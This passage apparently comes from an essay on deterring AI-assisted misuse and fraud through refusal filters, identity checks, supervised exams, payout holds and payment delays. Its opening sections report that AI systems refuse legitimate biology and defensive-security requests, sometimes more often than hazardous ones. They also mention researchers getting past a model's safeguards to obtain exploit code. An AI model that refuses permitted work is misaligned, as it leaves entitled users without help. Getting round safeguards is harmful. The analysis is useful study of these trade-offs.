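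The systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model began to reason, and systems that refused more of one kind of task also refused more of the other. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters reacted to wording rather than to the biology. But they wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid suspicious words, so filters would probably do better against a misuser who asks openly. They also do not think that a model should always accept every legitimate task.

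Since then, companies have loosened some filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Companies compete on such claims, but *RefusalBench* (2026) reported that, as of May, no shared evidence supported them for scientific work.

A filter also doesn't stop people who can get the same help elsewhere. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The new classifier therefore denied attackers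 very little, and it interrupted more harmless coding work than before.

Users can learn from blocks, just as game cheats learn from quick bans. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards, so that users could not tell when one had affected an answer, but it dropped this policy within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them. It still called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff" because users should know what affects their answers.

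Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including in biology. According to its help pages, the aim is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An honest user who triggers the filter once loses very little, while an attacker who tries 10,000 variations pays for each one. In theory, an immediate charge should also work well at deterring present-biased people. The company limits the charges to areas where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes.

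None of these sources tracks what people try after a block. In the companies' misuse reports, though, the campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and Zhipu's staff turned to other models.

### Identity checks and staged access

Hackers and people defending a network ask similar questions, so it is hard for a filter to tell them apart. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a contest in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help in 12.2 per cent of cases. For requests about making a system harder to attack, the rate was 43.8 per cent.

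Telling the models about the contest did not help. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for those requests fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. However, they appear to have retried only the refused requests, some of which might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The higher refusal rate is understandable, because an attacker can also claim to have permission.

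An identity check replaces the user's word with evidence. OpenAI offers such checks through Daybreak, its programme for security work. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, under which some models refuse less often. Daybreak Red is only for organisations and covers more advanced work, such as authorised tests of a system's defences. The specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Anthropic also limits its strongest model for cybersecurity and biology to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

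These checks also make later punishment more effective, because a verified security company can lose contracts and cannot replace its identity as easily as a fraudster replaces an email address.

Checks before access can shut out honest people who can't meet the requirements. Individuals may have to verify their identity and use hardware security keys, and a freelance researcher cannot apply for Daybreak Red at all. Approved users still get some refusals. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI rejected their application even though the identity check had succeeded. Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved the same person immediately. This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

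Having no identity check can also lock out permitted users. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

Staged access misses employees who abuse their position and intruders who steal an approved customer's credentials, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did with API keys. OpenAI reduces the risk from stolen credentials for GPT-6 Cyber by accepting requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. OpenAI's description of Daybreak does not include the number of approved users who have misused their access. Even a low number would be ambiguous, because the checks might deter approved users or simply exclude the people most likely to misuse the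 models.

### Supervised and oral assessment

A student without a phone or computer cannot use a chatbot in a supervised exam, even if they want to. Roberto Serrano's supervised final at Brown may have prevented a great deal of cheating, but the same students could still use a chatbot for their next essay. To find out whether the exam deterred them, a university would have to compare their later unsupervised work with that of similar students who had never taken such an exam.

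A later supervised exam can deter cheating on take-home work if students know about it in advance. Serrano's students learned only after the midterm that the final had to confirm their scores. If they had known beforehand, a high midterm score would have been worth little to them unless they knew the material well enough to repeat it.

An oral check does this for an individual essay. After submitting it, the student answers questions about the argument and the sources before the mark becomes final. Checking 150 students for 15 minutes each would take a lecturer 37.5 hours, which is hard to fit into a normal week, but checking a random fifth of them would take only 7.5 hours. If the check catches 80 per cent of the students questioned who did not write their essay, the overall chance of getting caught is 16 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Reading's markers. For a student who values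 a chatbot essay at 100, the penalty needed to outweigh the benefit falls from about 1,670 to 625.

The 80 per cent figure is a guess. A student who studies the chatbot's essay carefully could pass, though they would have learned something by doing so. Some honest students might fail to defend their own work because they are nervous or struggle to explain themselves in a second language. Supervised exams have similar drawbacks and can't test whether a student can carry out a long research project. They also require someone to watch the room, as the phone case in Bremen shows.

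### Holding back the money

When the reward is money, a platform can delay payment. Suppose it detects fraudulent accounts after 10 days on average, with the same chance every day. By the same formula as for illegal posts, an account goes undetected for another *t* days with probability e^(−*t*/10). Suppose the platform also holds each day's earnings for 10 days and cancels them if it detects the account during the hold. The account goes undetected for those 10 days with probability e^(−1), or 37 per cent, so the platform cancels 63 per cent of the earnings. With a 30-day hold, it cancels 95 per cent.

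The table applies this to the fraudster from the earlier example, who earns 20 a day and pays 60 for each new account.

| Payout hold | Earnings withheld | Paid out per account | Left after buying the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 200 | 140 |
| 5 days | 39% | 121 | 61 |
| 10 days | 63% | 74 | 14 |
| 12 days | 70% | 60 | 0 |
| 30 days | 95% | 10 | −50 |

To make this fraud unprofitable without a hold, the platform would have to cut its average detection time from 10 days to three. A 12-day hold achieves the same even if detection doesn't improve.

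This assumes that the platform eventually detects every account. Suppose instead that it never detects 20 accounts out of 100. Over 100 days, the 80 detected accounts earn about 16,000, while the other 20 earn 40,000. A 30-day hold still catches 95 per cent of what the detected accounts earn, but that is only 27 per cent of what all 100 accounts earn. Fraudsters would also adapt. If an account is less likely to attract attention while inactive, a fraudster could earn as much as possible in one day and then leave the account alone until the money arrives.

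An honest creator on the same income waits 30 days for the first payment and then receives 20 a day as before. The platform then always owes the creator 600. Borrowing that amount at 10 per cent interest would cost the creator 60 a year, less than 1 per cent of annual earnings. The wait is hardest for newcomers with no savings. A platform could shorten the hold for older accounts, but this would also help fraudsters who create accounts and store them for later.

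A *clawback* avoids the wait by paying at once and demanding the money back if a violation comes to light. But the platform then has to find the fraudster, who must still have the money. A clawback also deters less than paying after the check. At the pardoned Italian prisoners' average discount factor of 0.74 a year, having to repay 100 in five years feels like losing 22 today, so most of the temptation would remain even if repayment were certain.

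### AI-made songs and bot listeners

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected royalties for years from songs with hardly any human listeners. He used AI to make hundreds of thousands of tracks and had bots play them on up to 10,000 accounts at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). Prosecutors said streaming services would have noticed a huge number of plays of one song (The Washington Times, 2026). AI let Smith spread the plays over many songs. A billion plays across 200,000 tracks, for example, is only 5,000 per track.

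Michael Smith's scheme ran from 2017 to 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. A distributor, which delivers music to streaming services, flagged his streams as abuse in March 2018 and warned him in October that it would remove the songs. Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy" and kept collecting royalties for six more years. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) cites court papers for this history.

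A one-year payout hold would have helped only if somebody had acted on the flag. Otherwise, Smith would have received the same amount a year later. If the services had cancelled the held royalties in March 2018, he would have lost most of what the scheme had earned by then.

Punishment came much later. Authorities charged Smith in 2024, and in March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. That October, a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that the industry welcomed the sentence because it wants stronger deterrents.

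But to someone as impatient as the average pardoned Italian prisoner, a prison term that starts in eight and a half years matters about 8 per cent as much as one that starts today. Even if such a person had been certain in 2018 of serving four years after that delay, it would have deterred them less than a six-month term starting immediately. Other fraudsters might still take the sentence as a sign that prosecutors have become interested in this kind of fraud.

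The French streaming service Deezer instead excludes plays it considers fraudulent when it calculates royalties, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Many services divide a fixed pool of money according to each artist's share of all plays, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains, so every fake play that earns a royalty reduces what other musicians get. Excluding fake plays before payment protects those musicians directly, whereas a forfeiture in 2026 comes too late for a songwriter who needed the money in 2018.

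Up to 85 per cent of the plays of fully AI-made tracks on Deezer were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent of plays across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. These tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of all plays, so they can account for at most about a third of the fraudulent plays on Deezer. The percentages are Deezer's own estimates and exclude plays by any bots it failed to recognise.

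Withholding royalties does not seem to have deterred uploaders. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI tracks rose from about 10 per cent of Deezer's daily uploads in January 2025 to more than half, about 90,000 a day, by July 2026. Deezer considers fraud the main motive for most of these uploads. Fraudsters may carry on because the same tracks can earn money from other services. AI has also made songs so cheap to produce that an occasional payment may cover the cost of thousands of tracks. Uploads might have grown even faster without Deezer's policy, but that cannot be determined from these figures.

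Honest musicians can lose money too. Companies that sell bot plays present them as a legitimate way to build an audience, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. An inexperienced musician who pays for such promotion may not realise that it is fraud. A rival could also direct bots at a musician's songs to get them into trouble. A service that withholds only the royalties for the suspicious plays still pays the musician the rest, whereas a ban would end their income from that service.

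### Payment delays against fraud

Banks can use a similar hold when a customer sends money to a new recipient. The hold has to last until the victim notices the fraud. The table shows the share of fraudulent payments that a bank could stop, using the same formula as before with invented averages for how long victims take to notice.

| Delay before the payment goes through | Fake emergency call (1 day to notice) | Goods that never arrive (10 days) | Romance scam (90 days) |
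|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 days | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 14 days | Nearly 100% | 75% | 14% |

A short payment delay would work best when a caller with an AI-cloned voice pretends to be a relative who needs money at once. It gives the victim time to calm down and ring the real relative, much as Twitter's prompt gave angry users a moment to reconsider. Victims of a romance scam may trust the scammer for months, so a delay of a few days hardly helps them. For goods, an online marketplace can do better than a fixed delay by releasing the money only when the buyer confirms the parcel has arrived.

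A bank that delayed every payment for two weeks would make ordinary life very difficult for its customers. It could delay only large payments to new recipients, but some honest customers would still need to pay a deposit or a hospital bill that day. Scammers might also tell victims to split the sum into small payments or to use cryptocurrency. If fraud at the bank fell, the bank would therefore have to check whether its customers were losing less money overall before concluding that scammers had given up.

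### Rewards that nobody can hold back

A payout hold is useless against data thieves, who already have a copy of the data and can sell it or use it to break in elsewhere even if the victim refuses to pay a ransom. It is also useless against someone who wants dangerous knowledge. If a model has explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, its developer can close the account but cannot take the explanation back. This is a strong reason to block such requests in advance, even if doing so considerably hinders honest biologists.

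Someone who spreads a fake sexual image to humiliate a classmate gets what they want as soon as other pupils see it. A school can punish them and a court can award damages, but neither can make the pupils forget it. A platform can remove the image sooner, or it can check images before anyone sees them. Checking first delays everyone's posts by seconds if software decides and by hours if people do.

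An election winner could in principle lose the office, but a court would usually need strong evidence that a fake video had changed the result, and voters rarely know exactly what persuaded them. A platform could require advance approval for political advertisements, but this might block lawful satire like the Colorado video until after the vote.

Platforms can sometimes hold back part of such a reward. Deezer lets people upload AI-made songs but keeps them out of its recommendations and playlists. A social network could similarly show posts from new accounts to friends and followers immediately, but to strangers only after checking them. Honest new users would start with a smaller audience. The restriction would hardly affect someone who only wants to reach one classmate or one small school.
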